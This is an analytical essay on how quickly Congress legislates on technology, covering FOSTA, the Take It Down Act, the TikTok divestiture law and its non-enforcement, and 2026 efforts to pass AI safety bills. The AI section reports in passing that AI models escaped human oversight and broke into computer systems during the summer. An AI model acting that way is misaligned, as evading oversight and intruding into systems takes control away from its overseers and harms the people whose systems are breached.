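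Prosecutors, by contrast, hardly used the law. GAO found that between 2014 and 2020 the Justice Department brought at least eleven criminal cases against people who controlled websites for commercial sex, mostly under older statutes. By March 2021 the department had brought one case under FOSTA's aggravated offence, against the owner of CityXGuide, who later pleaded guilty. In an earlier case under the basic offence, a judge acquitted the defendant on that charge before the jury could consider it. One person had sought damages under the new crime's civil provision, but a court had dismissed the $26 million claim.

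Officials told GAO that FOSTA was new and that racketeering and money laundering charges already worked. In Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021), critics took the low number of prosecutions as proof that FOSTA had missed its target. Gretta Goodwin, who directed the GAO study, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that calling the law useless after three years "may be premature". She noted that it lets prosecutors seek longer sentences than the older laws do.

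Many sites shut down or left the United States in 2018, and supporters can also argue that a count of prosecutions misses this deterrent effect. But GAO could not separate FOSTA's effect from that of the Backpage seizure. Many operators moved their servers and domain names abroad, mainly to Europe, and continued to serve American customers. Sellers also spread out across social media and dating apps. The FBI's ability to find victims and traffickers fell significantly after Backpage closed, because Backpage had generally answered legal requests and foreign sites often do not.

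### What researchers know about sex workers' safety

Sex workers said online advertising let them screen clients and avoid working on the street. Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and researchers, surveyed about a hundred sex workers online after FOSTA passed. Almost three-quarters reported less stable incomes, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents chose to take part and were recalling earlier conditions, and the survey had no comparison group. It is good evidence that some people suffered, but it cannot show how common the harm was.

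The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp used a stronger method, but they studied the years before FOSTA, so their evidence bears less directly on the law. Craigslist had opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times, which let them compare killings of women in cities with and without the section. They estimated that it reduced all killings of women by at least a tenth, a surprisingly large effect for one advertising section.

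A letter from Senator Warren's office (2024) cited early findings that FOSTA and the closure of Backpage had undermined sex workers' health and safety. It called the research limited and asked two federal departments to study the subject. Congress had ordered GAO to study only damages and restitution, so GAO did not measure whether trafficking had declined or whether anyone was safer.

### The courts narrow the law

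The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, sued in June 2018 to overturn FOSTA. Its co-plaintiffs were Koszyk, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and Alex Andrews, who had created a website where sex workers could warn one another about violent clients. A trial judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the law threatened them. An appeals court revived it in 2020, and the same judge then upheld the law.

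On 7 July 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, also upheld FOSTA in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. USA* by reading its broadest words narrowly. In ordinary speech, "facilitate" means to make easier, so a website that explained how sex workers could take payments safely might be facilitating prostitution. In criminal law the word usually means aiding and abetting. The judges chose the criminal-law meaning because the statute pairs the word with "promote", which has a similar meaning, because Congress wrote "the prostitution of another person" and not prostitution in general, and because a wider reading might violate the First Amendment. FOSTA therefore does not cover advocacy, general safety advice or an archive of old web pages.

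The court did not decide whether the clause on past conduct was constitutional, because the plaintiffs had sued federal officials and only states and private parties could use it. The clause remains in the statute.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which helped bring the case, called the narrower reading a significant improvement but said that companies hosting other people's speech still faced uncertainty. Eric Goldman wrote on his blog (2023) that a constitutional law is not necessarily a good one. The ruling came more than five years after Craigslist closed its personal ads in 2018, so it did little for the people who had lost them.

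Courts have also read FOSTA narrowly in victims' lawsuits. The older trafficking law lets victims sue anyone who profited from a venture that the defendant "knew or should have known" was trafficking people. But FOSTA lifts Section 230's protection only if the website's own conduct was criminal, and the crime requires actual knowledge. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to a suit over sexual images of children that users had posted on Reddit, and ruled for the company because the plaintiffs had not shown that it knowingly took part in trafficking. The judges relied partly on the definition of "participation in a venture" that the Justice Department had warned about.

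Some victims have succeeded without FOSTA's exception. In August 2023 a federal appeals court in Chicago let a victim sue Salesforce, which had sold business software to Backpage. The judges held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned Salesforce's own services, not something it had published.

FOSTA is in force, and courts have upheld it in narrower form, but prosecutors and victims have rarely used it successfully. Its largest visible effect was that lawful websites closed sections before any court had interpreted the law.

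### From a Texas school to the Take It Down Act

In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an AI tool to make fake nude photographs of her and other girls and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for about nine months to get the pictures removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, first introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, as ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) records. His main co-sponsor was the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. He held a hearing in Dallas that June, and the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in December. Congressional leaders then put it in a year-end spending bill, but dropped it when Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package.

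Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the Take It Down Act in January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. A House committee approved it 49 to 1, and the House passed it under suspension of the rules on 28 April, 409 to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The criminal ban took effect immediately. It covers anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence for publication is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor.

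Websites and apps had a year to prepare for the second part. From 19 May 2026, any service that mainly hosts users' content must let people report such images. After a valid request, the service has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty for failing to comply at $53,088 per violation.

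### The objection about false demands

Civil liberties groups mostly accepted the need to punish people who publish intimate images without consent, but objected to the Take It Down Act's removal procedure. A removal request needs a signature, enough detail to find the image and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no way to contest its removal. Copyright law has had both safeguards since 1998. The removal duty also lacks the criminal ban's exception for matters of public concern.

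Suppose a newspaper posts a photograph of a naked protester on social media, and a political opponent who claims to represent the protester demands its removal. Under the Take It Down Act, the platform has two days to decide. It risks a large fine if it wrongly keeps the picture, but the Act protects it from liability if it wrongly deletes the picture in good faith, so most platforms would delete it. Critics also pointed to Trump's speech to Congress in March 2025, in which he said, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

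Supporters reply that victims cannot wait for a hearing, because strangers can copy a picture thousands of times in a day. They add that a moderator can usually see whether a picture shows nudity or sex, which is easier than judging whether a post is defamatory. The highest courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld their states' bans on publishing such images without consent.

These replies support the criminal ban and the deadline better than they address the concern about false removal requests. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and let people appeal after removal, or set fines for lying in a request, without delaying help for someone like Berry.

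### The first cases

Before the duty began, the FTC reminded Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and other companies of it. On 19 May 2026 the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms, including those that offer no way to request removal (FTC, 2026). In its guidance for businesses, it recommended giving each request a number so that victims could track it (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's first public targets under the Take It Down Act were twelve companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reported that the agency told them to comply immediately or face legal action. The Act regulates publishing and hosting but does not ban the tools, so the FTC objected that the companies had no process for removing images from their own sites. A company could meet that demand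 by adding a request form and still sell the software. The FTC also told each company that its letter was not a formal finding of a violation.

In September the FTC was still collecting complaints, asking victims in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) to report any platform that missed the deadline. By early December 2026, it appears that no platform had been fined and no court had ruled on the removal duty.

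Criminal cases have moved faster. In July, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relayed a report that federal prosecutors had found the law useful, though some of the cases raised serious questions. In September, Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reported that a judge had sentenced James Strahler to 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-made sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum sentences are much shorter, so other charges probably account for most of his sentence. The case shows that prosecutors can use the Act alongside older laws, but not how much the Act adds to them.

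The main court fight of 2026 over nudify tools concerns a Minnesota law that tried to ban the technology itself. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July to block the ban. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned such tools and xAI's chatbot Grok but argued that the law was far too broad. He also described how Grok was used to put people, including children, in bathing suits. The federal Take It Down Act generally does not cover such pictures, because its definition of covered images requires nudity or sexual conduct.

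### Broad liability or a defined duty

The two laws ask very different things of a website.

| | FOSTA | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a website liable | Intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, or knowing participation in trafficking | Failing to offer a removal process or to act on a valid request |
| How it learns what to remove | It must judge for itself | Someone reports a particular image |
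| Time to prepare | None, and part of the law covers past conduct | One year |
| Main enforcers | Prosecutors, state attorneys general and victims | The FTC |
| Maximum penalty | 25 years in prison for an operator | $53,088 per violation |
| Easiest way to avoid risk | Close a whole section | Delete every reported image |

Both laws encourage websites to remove too much, but the Take It Down Act limits the damage to single images, while FOSTA led companies to close services that thousands of people used lawfully. A site can also keep records to prove that it met the newer law's 48-hour deadline, whereas before *Woodhull* no record could prove that it had not "facilitated" anything. However, under the Take It Down Act, a false report is almost as effective as a true one at getting an image removed. Platforms or the FTC would need to publish figures on rejected and mistaken requests to show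 how often this happens.

Neither law came from an emergency session, and neither passed especially quickly. FOSTA took 373 days from introduction to signature, and the Take It Down Act took 335 days from its first introduction, or 123 from its second. The indecency ban of 1996 and its replacement in 1998 took about as long as FOSTA. Congress did move quickly in 2018 when it merged two bills in less than a week, with ten minutes of debate on the amendment. The Justice Department's two unresolved objections both concerned text from that amendment.

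## The TikTok law of 2024: upheld in court, then left unenforced

The TikTok law of 2024, officially the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. Congress passed it within 50 days of its introduction, and the Supreme Court upheld it without a dissent in January 2025. The ban took effect two days after the ruling, but President Trump instructed prosecutors five times in about eight months not to enforce it, and the government has not fined anyone for breaking it. Prosecutors also rarely used FOSTA, but no President told them not to.

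### Four years of failed attempts

TikTok shows short videos chosen by software that learns from what each person watches. It had about 170 million American users by 2024. American officials feared that China's government could demand data on those users from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, because Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work. They also feared that the government could secretly change which videos those users saw.

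Trump first tried to act against TikTok without Congress in August 2020, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). One order used emergency economic powers to prohibit dealings with ByteDance, but federal judges blocked it because it exceeded those powers. Another required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so that the new Biden administration could negotiate. For two years, ByteDance worked with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency group that reviews foreign ownership for security risks, on an agreement that would have let it keep TikTok under outside supervision. The talks stalled after officials decided that the draft did not reduce the risk enough.

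Congress used a spending bill in December 2022 to ban TikTok from federal government devices. In March 2023 a House committee publicly questioned TikTok's chief executive for about five hours. Intelligence officials also gave lawmakers classified briefings on how China could use the app, according to the Benton Institute's *Appeals Court Upholds U.S. Ban of TikTok*.

By 2024, courts had shown the limits of existing law, and officials had tested and rejected the main alternative to a sale. Restricting foreign ownership also had precedent. *House Report 118-417* pointed out that the United States had restricted foreign ownership of broadcast licences for more than a century, starting with the Radio Act of 1912.

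### Fifty days in Congress

Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the bill on 5 March 2024. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0 two days later. TikTok had urged its users to phone their representatives, and the calls overwhelmed some offices. On 13 March the House passed the bill under suspension of the rules, 352 to 65.

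The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which did not vote on it. The chair, Maria Cantwell, wanted to give ByteDance longer to find a buyer. House leaders then put a revised text into a foreign aid package. The AGORA database of technology laws dates the package to 17 April in its entry *21st Century Peace through Strength Act, Division D* (2024). The revised text allowed 270 days for a sale, up from 180 in the House bill, with one possible extension of up to 90 more.

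The Senate passed the package on 23 April, 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it the next day. The package also contained aid for Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific, and a second law on foreign access to Americans' data, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. Senators therefore never voted on the TikTok text by itself. The Supreme Court later cited both chambers' votes as evidence of "striking bipartisan support", but only the House vote is good evidence of such support.

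### How the ban works

The ban applies to companies that keep an app running, mainly app stores and hosting firms, and not to users. These companies may not help to "distribute, maintain, or update" an app that a foreign adversary controls. The maximum fine is $5,000 for each user, so a company that served all 170 million American users could in theory owe $850 billion.

The Act names TikTok and ByteDance directly. The President can add another app, after public notice and a report to Congress, if it has more than a million monthly users, is run by a company under an adversary's control, and poses a significant threat to national security.

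An app escapes the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which requires the President to determine two things:

- A foreign adversary no longer controls the app. The Act counts a stake of 20 percent or more, held by people or companies from an adversary country, as control.
- The sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

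The ban on TikTok was due to begin on 19 January 2025. The President could postpone it once, for up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Lawsuits challenging the Act had to start in the D.C. Circuit. Only the Attorney General could investigate violations and sue over them.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

TikTok and a group of its users sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit (2024) assumed that the strictest test for speech laws applied and held that the law passed it. The Supreme Court agreed on 18 December to hear the case, heard arguments on 10 January and ruled on 17 January.

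The justices doubted that a rule about who may own a company regulates speech, but they assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment applied. The law covered TikTok because of who controlled it, and the government's main reason for the law was to keep Americans' data from China. Because neither depended on the content of anyone's speech, the Court used intermediate scrutiny instead of strict scrutiny, the test that the internet bans of 1996 and 1998 had failed.

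The choice of intermediate scrutiny largely decided the case. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as warnings to users, limits on data sharing and the security agreement that officials had rejected. Under strict scrutiny, one equally effective alternative might have been enough to defeat the law, as filtering software was for the 1998 ban. Intermediate scrutiny allowed Congress to require a sale despite these alternatives.

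The justices relied on the public record and did not consider the government's classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers had not seen. The draft security agreement listed the data that TikTok collected, including users' typing rhythms. According to the FBI, a user who shared a contact list also gave TikTok the names, photographs and job titles of people who had never joined. The House committee's report described China's legal power to demand such data. The government did not have to show that China had obtained any of it. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of spying, but the Court deferred to Congress's prediction.

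The Court also did not rule on the argument that China might manipulate what Americans watched, because that justification might have been based on content. It concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of concerns about data alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, wrote that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

Preparation helped the TikTok law, just as a lack of it had hurt the indecency ban of 1996. Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he accepted the remedy partly because officials had spent years exploring alternatives with the company. He complained that the justices had only "a fortnight" to resolve a dispute affecting 170 million people, and the Court limited its ruling to TikTok.

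### Five orders not to enforce

The ban was due to begin on Biden's last full day in office, and he said he would not enforce it (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut down for American users on the night of 18 January and came back the next day, after Trump promised a reprieve. Trump had changed his mind about TikTok since 2020. He had campaigned on the app in 2024 and asked the Supreme Court to delay the deadline.

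On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days (*Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*, Federal Register, 2025). Four more orders followed.

| Order signed | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
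| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The White House's April order, *Extending the TikTok Enforcement Delay* (2025), barred penalties against "any entity for any noncompliance with the Act". Trump did not use the extension Congress had provided, which required certification that a sale was in progress. The pauses lasted about a year in all, four times as long as that extension would have allowed.

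Apple and Google did not trust the first order enough to act on it, and kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February 2025, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had written to reassure them. Charlie Savage of The New York Times reported that the other recipients of such letters included Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and T-Mobile. The Justice Department told Apple that the company had "committed no violation of the Act" and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it.

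Bondi argued that shutting TikTok down abruptly would interfere with the President's duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the Act should be read to avoid this. Rozenshtein (2025) disagreed in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and a President who could set aside any inconvenient law on that subject could do the same to sanctions or trade rules. Rozenshtein added that the Supreme Court has let a President override Congress on foreign affairs in narrow circumstances, such as deciding which country's claim to a territory to recognise. He also noted that courts may read an ambiguous statute to avoid a constitutional conflict, but that the Act was clear about how much extra time a President could give.

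The government's best defence is that officials cannot pursue every violation and courts rarely order them to bring a case. But declining to sue is different from promising companies in writing that they can keep breaking the law. Rozenshtein doubts that the promises would bind a later administration. The usual time limit for federal civil fines is five years, so an administration that took office in January 2029 might still have time to sue over conduct in 2025.

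Congress could have lawfully given TikTok more time. In January 2025 Senator Edward Markey asked for unanimous consent to extend the deadline by 270 days, but Senator Tom Cotton objected. Trump then granted a longer delay than Markey had sought, without a vote in Congress.

### The sale of January 2026

In the fifth order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, Trump found that a planned joint venture would be a qualified divestiture. The deal closed on 22 January 2026. The new company, TikTok USDS, has three main investors, the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, which hold 15 percent each. ByteDance holds 19.9 percent, just under the Act's 20 percent threshold for control. Other investors, some of whom also have stakes in ByteDance, hold the rest.

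The venture appears to meet the law's ownership test, but it is much less clear whether it complies with the ban on an operational relationship with ByteDance. The venture controls American users' data and is retraining the recommendation algorithm on it, and Americans hold most of the board seats. But ByteDance keeps TikTok's American advertising and online shopping businesses, and it originally developed the software. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute that had supported the law in court, warned that ByteDance would keep control of the source code and might still be able to manipulate what users see (FDD 2026). Gordon (2026), in Fortune's *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, thought the arrangement looked much like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Officials had judged that plan inadequate, but unlike the venture, it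 would have left ByteDance as the owner.

The public has little information with which to judge the deal. Markey (2026) wrote to the venture's president in May that it had disclosed little about its safeguards in four months. He added that he had criticised the law as "rushed and shortsighted", but that the security risk was real.

The administration has since treated the matter as closed. In July the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the 2022 ban on government devices no longer covered the app. The ban reaches apps from any company "owned by ByteDance Limited", and the office took "owned" to mean a controlling stake. It accepted the President's finding about the sale and took its description of the safeguards from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. Techdirt's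 *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the reading of "owned" and argued that the security concerns had vanished once Trump's allies gained control. On 10 August a White House budget office memo, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026), let federal agencies use TikTok again.

### Who can challenge a decision not to enforce?

When Trump approved the plan, Klonick and Rozenshtein (2025) wrote that nobody might ever learn whether it complied with the law. A court can decide the question only if somebody has a right to sue, and the people the law was meant to protect have trouble showing that the government's inaction injured them personally.

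Two software engineers, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, sued in March 2026 over the failure to enforce the law. They own shares in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and say that the President's help for a rival lowered the value of their investments. A former TikTok employee joined them under a pseudonym. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that the five extensions were illegal and that the venture still has a "deep" operational relationship with ByteDance. They also allege that Trump turned down a bid that complied with the law and was $6 billion higher.

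The government has asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding any of this. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government argues that shareholders cannot sue over losses to a company, that these losses are speculative, and that the 90-day limit for suing began with the September 2025 order. The petitioners count from the closing of the deal in January, which would make their suit timely. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit left the request to the judges who will hear the whole case, and they had not ruled by mid-November.

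Meta and Google would have a more direct claim as competitors, but neither is a party. Google has a reason to stay out because it distributes TikTok under the Justice Department's promise not to sue.

### Two readings of the record

The TikTok law gives supporters of fast lawmaking considerable evidence for their case. Congress wrote it in seven weeks, and it survived a free-speech challenge from a company with ample money and 170 million users. The threat of a ban also produced a change of ownership that two presidential orders and two years of talks had not. TikTok shut down on schedule, and two of the world's largest companies removed it from their app stores for nearly a month because they took the fines seriously.

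On the other reading, the law failed when it was supposed to matter. Congress had decided that TikTok could not operate under ByteDance's control after 19 January 2025, or after mid-April at the latest. TikTok did so until January 2026 with the government's written permission. Prosecutors could use older statutes instead of FOSTA, and the FTC could not find many of the callers who ignored the Do Not Call registry, but neither excuse applies to the TikTok law, which named its target.

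The second reading is stronger for 2025, when the violations were open and the government knew who was responsible. For late 2026, the answer depends on whether the sale was genuine. If it was, the Act achieved most of what Congress wanted, a year late. If ByteDance still helps run the algorithm, TikTok is breaking a law that the courts have upheld but nobody in office intends to enforce. Either way, the Act remains in force and a later President could reopen the question, so the new owners have some reason to stay independent of ByteDance.

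### Would slower work have prevented this?

More hearings would probably not have changed the outcome. Congress had already addressed delay in the text, allowing 90 days under stated conditions, and Trump's orders exceeded that limit. A slower bill might also never have become law. If Congress had taken another year, the bill would have gone to a President who now opposed a ban. The House majority of March 2024 was large enough to override a veto, but Republicans might not have repeated that vote against their own President.

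Congress slowed down only one part of the bill, the deadline, and that made matters worse. The House's original 180 days would have ended on 21 October 2024, under the President who had signed the law. The longer period ended the day before a new President took office. Even with the earlier deadline, Biden probably would not have shut down an app with 170 million users two weeks before an election.

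With more time, members might have asked what would happen if the Attorney General did nothing. Other technology laws do not depend on one official. Customers can sue under the video privacy law of 1988, and state attorneys general can enforce the children's privacy law of 1998. If Congress had given state attorneys general the same power over app stores, Bondi's letters would have given Apple and Google much less protection. But the Justice Department would have resisted sharing control over a question of national security, and companies might have faced different demands from different states. State enforcement would also have had no effect once the President certified a sale, because the Act leaves that judgment to him.

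After the orders began, Congress could have held up nominations, attached conditions to the Justice Department's budget or passed a longer deadline of its own. It did none of these in 2025, although most of the members who had voted for the law were still in office.

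## The 2026 request to keep the House in session for AI safeguards

In September 2026 the House, which had not responded to President Trump's TikTok orders in 2025, faced a demand for a much broader technology law. By 11 September Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter that asked Speaker Mike Johnson to bring members back at once and keep them in session until Congress acted on AI. Johnson declined, and the House left for its recess on 17 September. Congress had still not passed such a law by early December, but the leading bills had changed considerably since the letter.

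### The warnings and the letter

The immediate trigger for the request was a public warning in the second week of September, when current and former researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said AI could kill off humanity within a decade. Jacob Coxon had resigned over the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

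In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Over the summer, AI models also escaped human oversight and broke into computer systems.

Liccardo's letter asked the House to stay in session "until Congress advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". Solender (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* that members of both parties had suggested drastic steps of this kind that week. Three fellow Democrats, George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu, had co-signed by that afternoon. Five days later, 107 members had signed, just under a quarter of the House, all of them Democrats.

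### Why the signers wanted to stay

Their main argument was that the work was largely done. Trahan said that the proposals already existed and that Congress lacked only "the willpower to move them forward", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*. The letter cited two bipartisan bills:

- The FRONTIER Act, by Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would set national rules for developing and releasing the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models.
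- The AI Kill Switch Act, by Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require a way for humans to slow AI systems or shut them down.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act. That week, Johnson made time for a bill on data centres and energy costs.

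The signers accepted that "reasonable minds" might differ on how to regulate AI, but not on whether Congress had to act, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). A recess until 9 November would leave no chance to settle those differences before the elections.

Finally, Trahan, Lieu, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs all said on 16 September that voluntary self-audits were not enough. In the Senate, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compared AI with social media, where he thought Congress had failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

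The claim that bills were ready is true in a narrow sense, because the FRONTIER Act had a full text and sponsors from both parties. But neither Obernolte nor Moran, the Republican sponsors of the two bills in the letter, was among the 107 signers who asked to cancel the recess to pass them.

### Why Johnson refused

Axios reported on 13 September that Johnson wanted any law "done right", saw no agreed solution, and would recall members if one emerged. Two days later he called the warnings about extinction overstated and said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said the companies should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

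These reasons are hard to reconcile. If the only obstacle is that nobody has agreed on a text, more days in session might help, as the signers argued. But if companies can police themselves, no text is worth passing. The China argument was against a moratorium, which neither bill in the letter contained. The closest proposal was a later plan by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) described the plan at the end of the month.

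Johnson was on firmer ground about the votes. Trump had called the danger a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In August 2007, by contrast, it was the President who asked members to stay. A bill that passed the House would also have gone to a Senate where nobody had 60 votes lined up:

- The majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it, and did not know if it would get any traction.
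- John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no solution far enough along for a vote.
- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.
- John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a narrow "kill switch" bill, and told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections.

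Some of this was a disagreement over substance. Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Safety groups rejected that trade. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations told Senate leaders that their minimum was binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and the right of states to go further. Even the groups pressing hardest for a quick law were therefore asking for something the main Senate draft did not contain.

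### What happened during the recess

The Senate stayed in Washington after the House left, which gives a rough test of what more time would have done. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at immediate risk.

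Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible", but Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave the board too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal rules to address the patchwork of state laws. He said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

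Cruz had a point about the procedure, because unanimous consent would have taken a new regulator through the Senate without markup or amendments. The House, then in recess, would still have had to pass the bill. But Cruz had also helped write the unreleased Thune bill, so he was partly responsible for the closed drafting he complained of. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor of Warner's bill, thought senators should return before the election only if AI caused a catastrophe, and should otherwise take up the subject in the post-election session.

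The same day, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with the heads of AI and technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Afterwards Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" and more deliberation, but did not promise a bill. Asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

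The meeting produced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the President and the executives signed. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, lists specific steps, and states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. That wording gives regulators and courts no way to punish a company that does not comply.

The administration has since gone further than its September language suggested. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The article also describes a Senate proposal to require approval before each release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. The administration's measures arrived faster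 than any statute could have, but the current President could relax them as easily as he paused the TikTok ban, and a successor could drop them altogether.

Companies were also drafting legislation. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic, whose researchers had set off the September alarm, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which had already been proposed, and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

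### The November session

Members came back after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. New bills appeared quickly, but none received a vote. On 19 November Jacobs, Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text, and wanted Congress to move "swiftly" and to "get it right" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, which distributes congressional press releases. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act by then.

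Much of the committees' attention that week went elsewhere. House and Senate hearings questioned Huang about Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China.

### Three bills on the table in December

Each of the three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced AI and would let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who does the testing and what a model has to pass.

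| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | A licence: the regulator must approve each model before release | No binding federal safety standards |
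| How officials could stop a model | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency order | The regulator could refuse approval | The government could block a dangerous model |

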